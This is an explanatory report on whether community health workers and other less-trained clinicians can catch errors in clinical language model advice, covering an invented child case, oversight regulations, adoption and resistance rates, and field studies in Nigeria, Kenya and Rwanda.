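# Whether less-trained health workers can catch errors made by clinical language models

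## What a reviewer must know to catch a model's error

A clinical language model is a system that has learned from large amounts of text and answers questions about patients. A health worker enters the symptoms, and the model suggests a diagnosis, a treatment or a referral. Developers and health authorities usually deploy these models expecting a person to review the advice before anyone acts on it. That person may be a specialist in a teaching hospital, but in many rural clinics it is a less-trained health worker. This term covers anyone who treats or advises patients and either lacks a full medical qualification or has little experience, from village health workers to medical students and junior clinicians.

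Doing better with a model is easy to confuse with being able to judge its advice. A less-trained health worker can do much better on average with a model than without it and still be nearly useless at telling its good advice from its bad.

### One child, three wrong answers

In an invented case, a mother brings her fourteen-month-old daughter, who weighs 10 kilograms, to a community health worker. These workers have weeks or months of training, give basic care, and refer patients who need more. The girl has had a fever and a cough for two days and is breathing 52 times a minute. The mother says that this morning the girl went stiff and shook for about a minute. The worker types this into a phone, and the model's reply contains one of three errors.

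In the first version, the model recommends a 500-milligram paracetamol tablet every six hours for the fever, which is an adult's dose. Children usually get 10 to 15 milligrams per kilogram, so this girl should have 100 to 150 milligrams at a time. The recommended dose is more than three times the top of that range. To catch the error, the worker has to know that the dose depends on weight, and has to be able to calculate it or have a dosing chart. It is enough to suspect that 500 milligrams is wrong and look up the correct dose, without having memorized it.

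The second version gives correct doses and sensible advice on the cough, but it does not mention the shaking. A convulsion in a young child is a danger sign, one of a short list of findings that each call for urgent referral regardless of the child's other symptoms. To catch the omission, the worker has to recognise a convulsion from the mother's description, know that it is a danger sign, and remember this after reading a page of good advice about something else.

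In the third version, the model gives false reassurance that 52 breaths a minute is normal for a toddler with a fever, so the girl can stay at home and come back in three days if she is no better. World Health Organization (WHO) guidelines set the threshold for fast breathing at this age at 40 breaths a minute, and a child with a cough who reaches it needs treatment for pneumonia. The worker needs to know this threshold to catch the error. The error is harder to catch if the worker miscounts, enters 32, and gets a reassurance that follows correctly from the wrong number. Medical knowledge can't reveal that mistake from the reply, so somebody has to count the breaths again.

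The wrong dose is an error of commission, meaning that the answer contains something harmful or mistaken. Not mentioning the convulsion is an error of omission, because the answer should have covered it. False reassurance tends to combine the two. "She can stay at home" is a statement that a reviewer can dispute, but it does harm because it takes the place of a referral.

Omissions are harder to see because checking what is on the page does not reveal what is missing. A careful reader who checks the first reply line by line against a dosing chart will stop at the 500 milligrams, but will find every line of the second reply true. To notice the gap, the reader must already have worked out what a good answer would contain, which is most of the clinical work. *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* (Passerini, Gema and colleagues, 2025) describes the general difficulty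 as a paradox. People easily spot a model's nonsense on subjects they know well but overlook it on subjects they don't, so they must already have the right answer to be reliably safe from a wrong one. This is an argument from a perspective article, not an experimental result. It is a little too strong, because the worker with the chart did not have the right answer beforehand, only a way of getting it. But it does hold for omissions, unless the worker goes through a written list of danger signs whether or not the model has raised any of them.

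### Who does the reviewing

Community health workers usually learn a fixed set of problems, which in many programmes are childhood fever, cough, diarrhoea and malnutrition. They follow a card or phone form that sets out what to ask and what to give. Community health extension workers, a Nigerian cadre with a three-year diploma, are often the main provider in rural public clinics. They practise under written standing orders that cover a much wider range of patients, including pregnant women. Clinical officers, who work in Kenya, Malawi and several other African countries, typically study for about three years and then spend a year as interns. They diagnose and prescribe much as doctors do, and in some district hospitals they perform caesarean sections. Doctors study for five or six years before their internship, and specialists then train for several more years.

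More training does not always make a reviewer quicker to spot an error. A community health worker who drilled the danger signs last month may well react faster to the girl's convulsion than a newly qualified doctor who has spent the year on an adult surgical ward. Shorter trainings mostly leave out the ability to judge advice that falls outside the card, and language models, unlike cards, will give advice on anything. If the model proposes a drug that the card does not list, a doctor can consider what the drug does, what it interacts with and whether the dose is plausible for the patient's weight, but the community health worker has nothing to compare the advice with.

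### What the oversight rules assume

Official rules on clinical software lean heavily on the reviewer, and they take the reviewer's competence more or less for granted.

In the United States, whether clinical advice software is regulated depends partly on whether a health care professional can check its recommendations. Such software can count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, but Congress exempted software that meets four conditions. The FDA explains how it interprets them in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with ordinary medical information about the patient or from the literature. It must support a health care professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgment. It must also enable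 the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not primarily rely on them.

Under the last condition, the FDA mainly recommends that the software show its user the inputs, a plain-language account of how developers built and validated the algorithm, and anything missing or odd in the patient's data. The intended user should be able to understand this material independently. In one FDA example, about kidney failure, the user has "sufficient time and training to understand the practice guidelines" behind the advice. The FDA also says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything. A tool for children who have just had convulsions would probably fail for that reason alone.

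The FDA defines a health care professional as anyone whom a state, territory or other governing body has licensed, registered or certified to administer health care, from physicians to practical nurses and technologists. Software that advises patients or caregivers still counts as a device. Credentials are easy to verify, so it makes sense for a regulator to rely on them. But Nigeria also registers its health extension workers. If it adopted the FDA's definition, it would treat them as fit to review a model's advice without anyone having checked whether they are. The FDA's guidance also leaves the reviewer a lot to do. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against software that offers only one option, such as a single named antibiotic, when that is the only clinically appropriate option and the software meets the other conditions.

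The EU's AI Act places the duty on the deployer, the hospital or agency that uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers of high-risk systems must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This comes much closer to what the girl needs. Authority matters because a junior worker who spots the missing referral must also be allowed to overrule the machine. Support matters too, and could be as simple as a doctor who answers the phone.

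The duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment adopted in July, sets the starting date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, places medical devices under the later date. Systems already in use by then are mostly exempt unless their makers significantly change the design, but makers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amendment did not change the sentence about competence, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows. It did weaken a related duty by requiring organisations to take measures to support the development of their staff's AI literacy, rather than to ensure it.

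Even the 2028 date may not apply to medicine. In September 2026 the TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that a pending reform of European device law would take medical devices out of the AI Act.

WHO's advice is not binding, but it reaches health ministries in the countries where less-trained workers see most of the patients. Its guidance on large multi-modal models (language models that can also take in images and other data) appeared in January 2024 as part of *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*. The legal site BioDiritto, which cites a 2025 edition, summarises one principle in its *World Health Organization guidance on artificial intelligence for health*, that health care professionals must keep meaningful oversight of decisions that AI supports. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong,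 Rogers and colleagues (2026) also read the guidance as emphasising the involvement of qualified professionals, but a village clinic may have no such professional within an hour's drive.

Neither the FDA's four conditions nor Article 26 sets a figure for how many wrong answers a reviewer should catch, and research has not established one. Strong and colleagues reviewed 140 empirical studies of people working with AI in health care. About 86% reported a positive result, whether better performance, saved time or acceptance by users. Few examined patient outcomes or whether people's trust matched the system's reliability. Strong and colleagues also define clinicians as licensed professionals, which excludes many community health workers.

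### Automation bias and two rates

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough, even when other evidence contradicts it. The FDA says it can do harm by leading a clinician to follow incorrect advice, or to fail to act because the software gave no prompt. The agency calls these errors of commission and omission, terms used above for the model's answers but here for the clinician's conduct. According to For The Record, WHO's guidance warns that professionals and patients may miss errors they would otherwise have found, or hand difficult choices to the model when they should not. Language models seem particularly likely to cause automation bias because, as Passerini and colleagues point out, their false statements are as coherent and well written as their true ones.

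Some workers follow wrong advice because they have no way to tell it is wrong, which is different from automation bias. A worker who knows that a convulsion means referral, but sends the girl home after reading a reply that ignores the convulsion, is over-relying on the model. If a worker never learned that paracetamol is dosed by weight and has no chart, they have no evidence against the 500 milligrams, and it is reasonable for them to follow a source that is usually right. The girl gets the wrong treatment either way, but a warning about trusting machines too much might help the first worker and can do very little for the second, who needs a chart.

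Researchers can get some grip on this by asking people to answer a case alone, then showing them the model's answer, then letting them revise. Two rates come out of that procedure:

- The adoption rate: among cases where the person was wrong and the model right, the share in which the person switched to the model's answer.
- The resistance rate: among cases where the person was right and the model wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

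In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) call adoption of correct model advice "relative AI reliance" and resistance to wrong advice "relative self-reliance", terms from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues. An ideal reviewer would score 100% on both. A reviewer who defers indiscriminately, which Chanda and colleagues associate with automation bias, would show high adoption and almost no resistance. A reviewer who ignores the model would show perfect resistance but no adoption, which also harms patients.

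The resistance rate covers only cases in which the person started with the right answer, so it excludes the worker without a chart, who did not. Assessing such workers also requires measuring unaided accuracy, which is how often a person is right without the model.

### From the two rates to accuracy

With these three quantities and the model's own accuracy, one can work out what a model does to a person's results:

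*change in accuracy = P(person wrong, model right) × adoption rate − P(person right, model wrong) × (1 − resistance rate)*

P stands for the share of all cases. The first product is the share in which the model's answer corrects a person's mistake, and the second is the share in which it leads the person to give up a right answer. The formula omits cases where the person and the model are both right or both wrong, on the assumption, which is nearly true, that seeing the model's answer changes nothing there. Chanda and colleagues studied 46 dermatology physicians, who had an adoption rate of 64% and a resistance rate of 65%. The formula predicts a gain of 12.6 percentage points for them, and they gained 11.8. The difference is six decisions out of 736, in which physicians apparently gave up a right answer that the model shared.

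In a hypothetical example, a model is right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of the user's. Its users are a less-trained worker who is right 50% of the time unaided and a doctor who is right 80% of the time unaided. Both adopt the model's good advice at the same rate, but the doctor resists its bad advice nearly twice as often.

| Invented figures | Worker | Doctor |
|---|---|---|
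| Unaided accuracy | 50% | 80% |
| Adoption rate | 65% | 65% |
| Resistance rate | 35% | 65% |
| Cases where only the model is right | 45% | 18% |
| Gain from adopting its answer | 29.25 points | 11.7 points |
| Cases where only the person is right | 5% | 8% |
| Loss from giving way to it | 3.25 points | 2.8 points |
| Accuracy with the model | 76% | 88.9% |

The worker gains 26 points and the doctor about 9, so on average the model helps the worker more.

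The results are different in the tenth of cases where the model is wrong. The worker alone would have decided half of these correctly. With the model, the worker keeps 35% of those correct decisions, so 17.5% of patients who receive wrong advice still get the right decision. The doctor alone would have decided 80% correctly and keeps 65% of those, which gives 52%. These are the percentages to use if the reviewer is supposed to be the safeguard, and in this example the worker misses more than four in five of the model's errors and the doctor misses about half.

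An adoption rate of 65% means that the worker switches to the model's answer in 65% of the cases where switching is right. A resistance rate of 35% means that the worker also switches in 65% of the cases where switching is wrong. At least by this measure, then, the worker is not telling good advice from bad, and the whole gain comes from the model being right more often than the worker. Whenever the two switching rates are equal, the formula reduces to the switching rate times the gap between the model's accuracy and the person's, which here is 65% of 40 points, or 26 points.

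The average also depends little on catching errors. If the model's errors are not independent of the worker's, and the model goes wrong only on cases that the worker would also have got wrong, perhaps because those cases are hard, the worker still ends up at 76%. But the worker catches none of the model's errors, because the worker was never right when the model was wrong. Under the same assumption, the doctor drops from 88.9% to 86.5% and also catches none. Some overlap in errors seems likely, since an unusual presentation can mislead both people and models.

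Average accuracy is not enough to decide whether a reviewer is worth having, because the formula counts an unnecessary referral and a missed convulsion as one error each. In the example, a worker who accepted everything the model wrote would be right 90% of the time, which is better than the 76% and even better than the doctor. If all errors were equally bad, that would be a reason to do without the reviewer. But most of the model's errors could be of either kind, so one has to know which of them the reviewer stops.

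I suspect that experiments overstate how well reviewers resist wrong advice when they have people answer before seeing the model's advice. People who have just committed to an answer have a reason to defend it. In a clinic, the worker may read the model's advice before forming any view of the girl, and so have no earlier answer to defend.

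## Nigerian extension workers reviewing a model's second opinion

In the first five months of 2025, 21 community health extension workers in Kano, a city in northern Nigeria, wrote a care plan for each patient, read a language model's comments on it, and then revised the plan or left it as it was. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had more evidence to check those plans against than most researchers do. A physician also examined every patient, and laboratory tests showed which of them had malaria, anaemia or a urinary tract infection.

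### Two plans for every patient

The study took place in two private clinics owned by EHA Clinics. Each worker saw between 25 and 40 patients, for a total of 660. Many of these patients were outside an extension worker's usual range. The workers said they would ordinarily have referred 77% of the patients to a physician, and the physicians judged a third to be seriously ill.

The worker took the history, examined the patient and entered a diagnosis, tests and drugs in the clinic's electronic record. No test results were back yet, so a prescription could be conditional, such as an antimalarial to be given only if the malaria test was positive. The software turned the entry into a note and sent it to the model with a prompt to respond as an attending physician would, with short, specific advice. The prompt also listed the tests the clinic could do and some of the clinic's rules, such as testing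 for malaria only when nothing else explained the fever. The model was the September 2024 version of o1-mini, according to the researchers' January 2026 update to their entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a register of trials in economics. It is a small model that newer ones have long since surpassed.

The researchers had trained the workers to treat the feedback as potentially flawed and to adopt only the advice they agreed with, so a lack of warning would not explain any poor choices about which advice to follow.

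A medical officer, a fully trained physician, took each patient's history again and provided the actual treatment, so no patient was treated under a worker's plan. Research staff then offered the three laboratory tests to patients with relevant symptoms, even if nobody had ordered them. The same physician read the worker's two plans, usually that evening or the next day. They were labelled A and B, and the physician did not know which one came after the feedback. The physician recorded the errors in each plan and estimated how much harm the patient would have suffered under it.

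For the first few weeks, a software fault always put the earlier plan first. The researchers fixed this by 25 February and discarded the physicians' ratings from before then, which left 491 visits, 450 of them with usable ratings. Comparisons that do not depend on a physician's opinion use all 660 visits.

### Many changes and little improvement

After reading the feedback, the workers changed the tests in 33% of their plans, the diagnoses in 41% and the prescriptions in 54%. In 95% of visits, they said the feedback had helped them provide better care.

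The physicians saw little of the improvement. They found something wrong with 64% of the plans that workers wrote unaided, and the feedback lowered that by 0.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 4 points to an increase of about 2, so a large benefit is unlikely. The physicians rated the two plans equal for harm in 51% of cases. In the rest, they preferred the later plan only slightly more often than the earlier one, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

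The workers' own mistakes were mainly omissions. Roughly 40% of the unaided plans lacked a diagnosis, a drug or a care instruction that the physician thought necessary. About 20% contained a wrong or unnecessary diagnosis, and a similar share contained a wrong or unnecessary drug. A second opinion ought to be most useful for omissions, because it can raise something the worker never considered. It helped a little, reducing the share of plans missing a drug by 2.5 percentage points and the share missing instructions by 2.2, but the share missing a diagnosis did not fall. Tests that the physicians considered useless rose from 8 to about 10 per hundred patients.

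There is slight evidence that the feedback prevented a few of the worst plans. Abaluck and colleagues looked at plans whose expected harm was as great as in the worst 5% of unaided plans. Their text reports a 1.1-point reduction in such plans and calls it weakly significant, but their table reports a 0.9-point reduction that is not significant. A real reduction would matter a good deal, since a reviewer or model that stopped only disasters would hardly change the average. The study is too small to establish whether the reduction is real.

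The laboratory results do not depend on anybody's opinion of the plans. In the table below, "negative" includes patients without relevant symptoms, whom the researchers did not test.

| | Malaria | Urinary tract infection | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a known result | 575 | 354 | 449 |
| Positive patients | 15 | 15 | 49 |
| Positives in worker's test orders, before feedback | 13 | 2 | 4 |
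| Positives in worker's test orders, after feedback | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Positives in physician's test orders | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Negatives in worker's test orders, before feedback | 300 | 25 | 37 |
| Negatives in worker's test orders, after feedback | 278 | 38 | 60 |
| Negatives in physician's test orders | 129 | 11 | 16 |

For malaria, the feedback removed 22 tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. The workers had been ordering far too many malaria tests for the dry season, when the study ran and malaria is rare. But much of this gain came in the first weeks. In the 491 later visits, the reduction in negative malaria tests was only 1.4 points and not distinguishable from zero, while the extra testing for the other two conditions persisted.

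For anaemia, the workers added 24 tests with a known result and found one more anaemic patient. Testing 24 adults picked at random from the same group would have found two or three. The 14 added urine tests found one more infection. A urine test costs about 50 US cents, so even a poor yield could be worth the money, and Abaluck and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about costs. They also checked whether patients would have received the right treatment for the three conditions. Before the feedback, the plans got this wrong in 7.4% of the combinations of patient and condition. Afterwards, the error rate was 0.4 percentage points lower, again within the range of chance.

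### The reviewers who liked the revised plans

Academic physicians in Kano, who had four years of postgraduate training in family and community medicine, saw much more improvement. Two of them reviewed the written notes for each of 59 patients, also without knowing which plan came after the feedback. The researchers picked these patients because the on-site physician had rated the unaided plan as very harmful, or one plan as much worse than the other.

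By the academics' ratings, the feedback cut the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points, from 63%, and the share that risked long-term harm by 8 points, from 20%. The on-site physicians' ratings for the same 59 patients showed no significant change and, if anything, favored the plans written without the feedback.

Most of the disagreement seems to concern high blood pressure. The prompt instructed the model to treat it as a low priority unless there were signs of severe heart disease. Yet the model's sample reply in the paper begins with a reading of 163/107 and warns that naproxen, a painkiller the worker had prescribed, can raise blood pressure. This looks like good advice, and the academics may have given it more weight because they knew more about long-term risk. The on-site physicians had met the patients, though, and may have doubted that someone who came about a painful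 leg would keep taking blood pressure tablets for years. Abaluck and colleagues cannot say which explanation is right. The two groups' judgments about whether a plan would cause short-term harm agreed barely more than they would have by chance, so neither set of ratings is very precise.

In the World Bank's edition of the paper, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that this kind of support for frontline workers is "not yet a public health priority" in low- and middle-income countries. That conclusion concerns the average effect, which could have stayed flat because the model's advice was poor, because the workers ignored good advice, or because they followed good and bad advice alike.

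### Which suggestions the workers followed

To separate these possibilities, the researchers used a second language model, GPT-5, to split each reply into individual suggestions and compare them with the physician's plan. A suggestion was classed as moving towards the physician's plan if following it would remove or reduce a difference between the worker's plan and the physician's, such as a missing drug, and as moving away if it would create or widen one. In another pass, GPT-5 compared the worker's two plans and labelled each suggestion as followed or ignored.

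The model suggested 3.76 changes per patient. Of these, 53% were towards the physician's plan, 35% were away from it, and the direction of the other 12% was unclear. The workers followed 34% of the suggestions, and 58% of those they followed were towards the physician's plan, only slightly more than the 53% expected from choosing at random. Abaluck and colleagues call the human in the loop "far from a perfect safeguard".

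A more direct measure is how often the workers followed each kind of suggestion. The paper does not report these rates, so the percentages below are ratios of averages calculated from its table, dividing the mean number of suggestions followed by the mean number made.

| Subject of the suggestion | Towards, per patient | Followed | Away, per patient | Followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.98 | 37% | 1.32 | 34% |
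| Prescriptions | 0.49 | 52% | 0.43 | 35% |
| Tests | 0.37 | 48% | 0.49 | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 0.36 | 34% | 0.16 | 11% |
| History and examination | 0.73 | 24% | 0.22 | 23% |

Overall, the workers were almost as likely to follow a suggestion that moved them away from the physician's plan as one that moved them towards it. If each suggestion were an independent observation, the margin of error on the difference between the two rates would be about 4 points either way, so the difference could be zero. The true margin is wider because all the observations come from the same 21 workers.

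The first row is very roughly comparable to the adoption and resistance rates. The Kano workers adopted 37% of the helpful suggestions and resisted 66% of the unhelpful ones. The dermatology physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues resisted wrong answers about as often, but they adopted 64% of the right ones. The Kano workers resisted unhelpful suggestions mostly because they ignored about two thirds of all suggestions, which doesn't look like simple automation bias. The comparison is loose because the dermatology figures are about whole cases with a known answer, while the Kano figures are about single suggestions measured against one physician's plan.

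The overall row makes the workers look somewhat worse than they were. More than a third of the helpful suggestions were for further questions or examinations. Workers seldom acted on suggestions of this kind, whether or not they were helpful, which lowers the overall rate for helpful suggestions. Without that category, the rates are 45% and 36%. The gap is 17 points for prescriptions and 22 for advice to the patient, both too large to attribute to chance on the same rough statistical test. The workers therefore showed some judgment about drugs and advice to patients, but almost none about tests.

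The most likely reason, which the study did not test, is that an unnecessary test seems harmless. EHA Clinics had trained its staff in rules against overusing antimalarials and antibiotics, so workers had some grounds for refusing a drug. An extra blood test costs little and might find something. Most of the model's suggestions about tests led away from the physician's plan, and workers followed these at nearly the same rate as suggestions that led toward it, so their test orders moved further from the physician's.

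The workers gained very little by choosing which suggestions to follow. They made 0.30 more changes per patient towards the physician's plan than away from it. If they had followed a random third of the suggestions, the figure would have been 0.22, so their judgment gained about one net change towards the physician's plan for every 14 patients. Accepting every suggestion would have given 0.66. As in the invented example of the worker and the doctor, accepting everything would have been better than choosing, if all differences matter equally.

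Even the prescription figure is not reassuring for patients. Workers adopted about a third of the drug changes that moved their plans away from the physician's, although they had heard that the advice might be wrong and had already written down their own plans.

Clinical officers in Kenya did not obviously filter any better. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 records from 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where staff could request a model's feedback on their notes. The reviewers found harmful recommendations in 115 records. The clinical officers appeared to have adopted the harmful advice fully in 25 of these and partly in 42, which is 58% together. Across all the records, they changed anything at all in response to the model in only 38%. Those two figures are not strictly comparable,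 because good feedback on a good note may leave nothing to change. Still, they give no sign that harmful advice met more resistance than the rest. (The same clinics later tried red alerts for the most serious problems, as Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, describe.)

### Errors noticed and errors reported

After each visit, the Kano workers could report that the feedback had contained a medical error. They did so in 0.5% of visits, or about three out of 642. When they left the study, however, 10 of the 18 who answered the question (56%) agreed that the model had made errors.

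Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the paperwork put people off reporting errors. According to their pre-analysis plan, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2025), anyone who reported an error also had to describe it. Their explanation is plausible, because if those ten workers had each noticed a single error during their weeks in the study, there should have been at least ten reports. Some of them may also have been thinking of lapses too small to call medical errors, as nearly half the workers complained that the feedback was vague or wordy.

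The workers rejected about two-thirds of the model's suggestions but reported almost none of them as mistakes. A developer who monitored the tool through its error button would have concluded that it was right 99.5% of the time. Noticing errors also did little to reduce the workers' confidence, since 17 of 19 said at the end of the study that they trusted the model's advice.

One worker ordered a rapid malaria test and an antimalarial drug for a patient. The model's feedback was to "ensure the malaria RDT test is positive" before starting treatment, which was correct and in line with the clinic's rules. The worker then deleted the test and kept the drug, an error that was neither adoption of the feedback nor resistance to it. The patient turned out to have malaria, so the drug would have been right, but only by luck. Among the malaria tests that workers ordered before the feedback, 96% of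 those with a known result were negative, so a worker who repeatedly made this mistake would mostly be treating people without malaria.

Abaluck and colleagues attribute the case to user error. The model's advice was sound and the worker apparently tried to act on it, but the plan ended up worse than before. An experiment that scores only whether people accept or reject a model's answer would miss this kind of failure.

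### How far to trust the follow rates

The physician's plan is a questionable standard for judging the model's suggestions. The laboratory table shows that the physicians ordered malaria tests for only 9 of the 15 patients who had malaria, fewer than the workers did, and anaemia tests for only 4 of the 49 who were anaemic. A suggestion to test one of the other 45 for anaemia would have counted as away from the physician's plan even though it was right. The blood pressure advice that the academic reviewers liked would also have counted as away from the plan. Some of the "unhelpful" suggestions that workers followed were therefore good, and the workers' judgment may have been better than the follow rates imply. This is a weak defence of their decisions about tests, however, because the extra anaemia tests they accepted found fewer cases than random testing would have.

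GPT-5's labels are a bigger worry. *Reproducibility package for Can LLMs Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues, 2025) reports that a World Bank team reran the code and reproduced the paper's tables, but this cannot show whether the labels used in them were right. GPT-5 rated 96% of the unaided plans as potentially causing short-term harm, while the on-site physicians rated 52% that way. The count of suggested changes is also unstable. *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues, 2025) reported 2.83 per patient in preliminary results from September 2025, and the later paper reports 3.76.

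Random labeling mistakes would make the workers look less discerning than they were, because each group of suggestions would contain some that belonged in the other. If GPT-5 got the direction wrong one time in five, a true gap of about 7 points would show up as 4, though even a 7-point gap would make the workers a weak filter.

A direct count of the differences between the workers' plans and the physicians' provides a check on GPT-5's labels. By those labels, the test suggestions that workers followed should have added about 0.04 differences per patient, which is close to the 0.035 rise in the direct count for the three main tests. For prescriptions, the labels imply about 0.10 fewer differences per patient, but the direct count rose by 0.035. The two measures differ because the direct count excludes doses and includes changes that the model never suggested, but the mismatch still casts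 some doubt on the 52% and 35% for prescriptions, which are the best evidence that the workers could tell good suggestions from bad.

In the preliminary results, each worker's unaided plan differed from the physician's in 3.7 ways on average. The model made a relevant suggestion about fewer than one in ten of these differences, so even a careful reading of its feedback could not help workers with the rest.

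The workers knew that no patient would be treated according to their plans. It is hard to say which way this affected the results. With researchers watching, no queue of patients, and nobody demanding an injection, the workers may have read the feedback more carefully than they would on an ordinary day. But a bad suggestion is easier to accept when it can't hurt anyone. EHA's extension workers are also better trained than most, according to Sautmann and colleagues, so a typical rural clinic would probably not do better.

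The January 2026 paper also doesn't report the results of two analyses in the pre-analysis plan. The first was a comparison of the workers' referral decisions with the physicians', before and after the feedback. Referral is the decision that matters most for a child with a danger sign. In the second, the academic reviewers were to judge whether the model had made mistakes and whether following one had made a worker's plan worse. This would be a more direct test of the workers as reviewers than any of GPT-5's labels.

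### Notes that misled the model

Part of the trouble was that the model received only the worker's note, so it had no information about symptoms the worker had not asked about. Abaluck and colleagues tested how much this mattered by building artificial notes. They combined the physician's record of the patient's symptoms and examination with the worker's diagnosis, tests and prescriptions, and ran the result through the same model with the same prompt. Any change in the advice would then come from the better description of the patient.

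The advice on tests improved. Suggestions towards the physician's test orders rose from 0.37 to 0.47 per patient, and suggestions away from them fell from 0.49 to 0.42, so the helpful ones outnumbered the others for the first time. Suggestions about drugs and advice to patients hardly changed. Overall, the model still made about 1.25 suggestions per patient that led away from the physician's plan, compared with 1.32 before. Either the physicians' notes were incomplete too, or the model drew different conclusions from the same facts, and the experiment cannot show which.

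The rerun involved no workers, so it does not show whether they would have filtered the better advice more successfully. But it does suggest that the worker's and the model's errors are connected, particularly for tests. The worker who left a symptom out of the note also reviews the advice, and is badly placed to notice that the advice does not account for that symptom.

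## Frontline workers in Nigeria and Rwanda answering with and without a model

A study in Lagos found clearer gains for extension workers than the Kano study did. Moosa, Malumi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, asked 12 doctors, 12 nurses and 12 community health extension workers to answer the same 15 questions twice, once using their own knowledge and usual resources and once with help from ChatGPT-3.5, the free version at the time. The questions were about pregnancy, newborns, family planning and sexually transmitted infections, and came from women at an outreach event run by mDoc, the digital health company that employed most of the researchers.

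Three physicians and a nurse scored each of the 1,080 answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, without knowing which answers had involved ChatGPT.

| Median score, without → with ChatGPT | Extension workers | Nurses | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4 → 4 | 4 → 4 | 4 → 4 |
| Safety | 4 → 4 | 4 → 4 | 4 → 4 |
| Fit with local circumstances | 3 → 4 | 4 → 4 | 4 → 4 |
| Completeness | 3 → 4 | 3 → 4 | 4 → 4 |
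| Empathy | 3 → 4 | 3 → 4 | 4 → 4 |
| Overall preference | 3 → 4 | 3 → 4 | 4 → 4 |

Moosa and colleagues report a statistically significant improvement on all six qualities. With 540 answers on each side, a shift can be significant but too small to change the median, which apparently happened for accuracy and safety. The four raters also agreed least about safety.

The nurses and extension workers gained most, partly because the doctors' unaided answers already had a median of 4 on every measure and so had less room to improve. The model also supplied what the other two groups' answers tended to lack. Answers written with ChatGPT averaged about 120 words, compared with 75 without it. A longer answer can cover more points and include a kind sentence, which would raise completeness and empathy without making anything in the answer more correct. The longer answers were also harder to read, by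 about one and a half school grades on a standard formula.

Eight of mDoc's members, none of them clinicians, compared a sample of the answers in pairs. When the answers came from extension workers, the members found the ChatGPT version more trustworthy in 70% of comparisons and more caring in 75%. Six of the eight had university degrees, so women with little schooling might have chosen differently.

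### Whether the workers corrected anything

The raters never scored ChatGPT's own answers to the 15 questions, so readers can't tell whether a worker corrected the model's text or copied it. The workers improved on ChatGPT's answers if those alone would have earned a 3, but made them worse if they would have earned a 5. Moosa and colleagues also don't report how many mistakes ChatGPT made, or how many of them remained in the workers' answers.

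In a survey afterwards, participants rated their agreement with the statement that they sometimes disagreed with ChatGPT, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Doctors averaged 2.7, nurses 2.3 and extension workers 1.5. All three groups had asked it the same questions, so they probably saw similar answers, and the doctors found more to object to. Doctors were also much more inclined to trust their usual resources over ChatGPT for clinical work, at 3.5 against about 2.2 for the other two groups. Five of the doctors had used ChatGPT for medical purposes before, but only one of the extension workers had. These results are only a hint that the extension workers missed errors, since the doctors may have objected to matters of taste.

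A smaller problem with the comparison is that everyone answered every question twice, and people may do better the second time. The study scrambled the order of the questions but doesn't report whether half the participants started with ChatGPT.

Two Kenyan studies looked at real patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) covers 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians in 15 clinics. Clinicians with a model made fewer wrong diagnoses, prescribed fewer inappropriate drugs and left fewer gaps in patients' histories. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of patients whose clinicians had no model, a difference that could be due to chance. Agweyu and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinical officer had the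 model and 2.0% of the other patients. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. Any benefit to patients over two weeks is probably modest.

There is reasonably good evidence that models help workers on average, at least with the quality of what they write and decide. But as the arithmetic of the two rates showed, a worker can improve that much while still following nearly all of a model's bad advice.

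### The Rwandan study

A study in Rwanda compares the decisions of community health workers with those of a model and a panel of doctors for the same patients. The workers never see the model's advice. PATH, the non-profit leading the study, calls it a "silent" trial in *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* (2025).

*Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for the Rwandan study. The researchers pick 50 workers at random in each of two districts. Workers in Nyabihu follow a decision tree on a phone app, and those in Musanze use paper. The workers record ordinary consultations about new complaints, with a target of 800 usable recordings. Software transcribes each recording and translates it from Kinyarwanda into English. The researchers then remove the worker's decision and give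 the rest to GPT-4, which produces a referral decision, five possible diagnoses and a proposed plan.

A blinded panel of three general practitioners reads the same transcript and reaches a consensus on whether the patient needed referral. The study's main outcome compares the worker's and the model's judgments with that consensus. The panel later judges the referral again, knowing how the patient was after 5 or 14 days. The analysis will separate missed referrals from unnecessary ones.

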